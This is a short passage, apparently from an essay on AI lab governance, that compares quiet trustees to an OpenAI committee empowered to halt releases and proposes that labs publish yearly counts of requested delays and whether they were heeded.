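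Trustees who say nothing in public may have done nothing, or they may have persuaded managers in private, as Ben & Jerry's directors said they did over the Waterbury factory. The 2025 memorandum describes the OpenAI committee's power to halt a release, but not how the committee has used it. Each lab could make its controlling body easier to judge by publishing each year how often that body asked for a delay or a change and whether the company complied. The lab could do this without revealing anything sensitive about its models.
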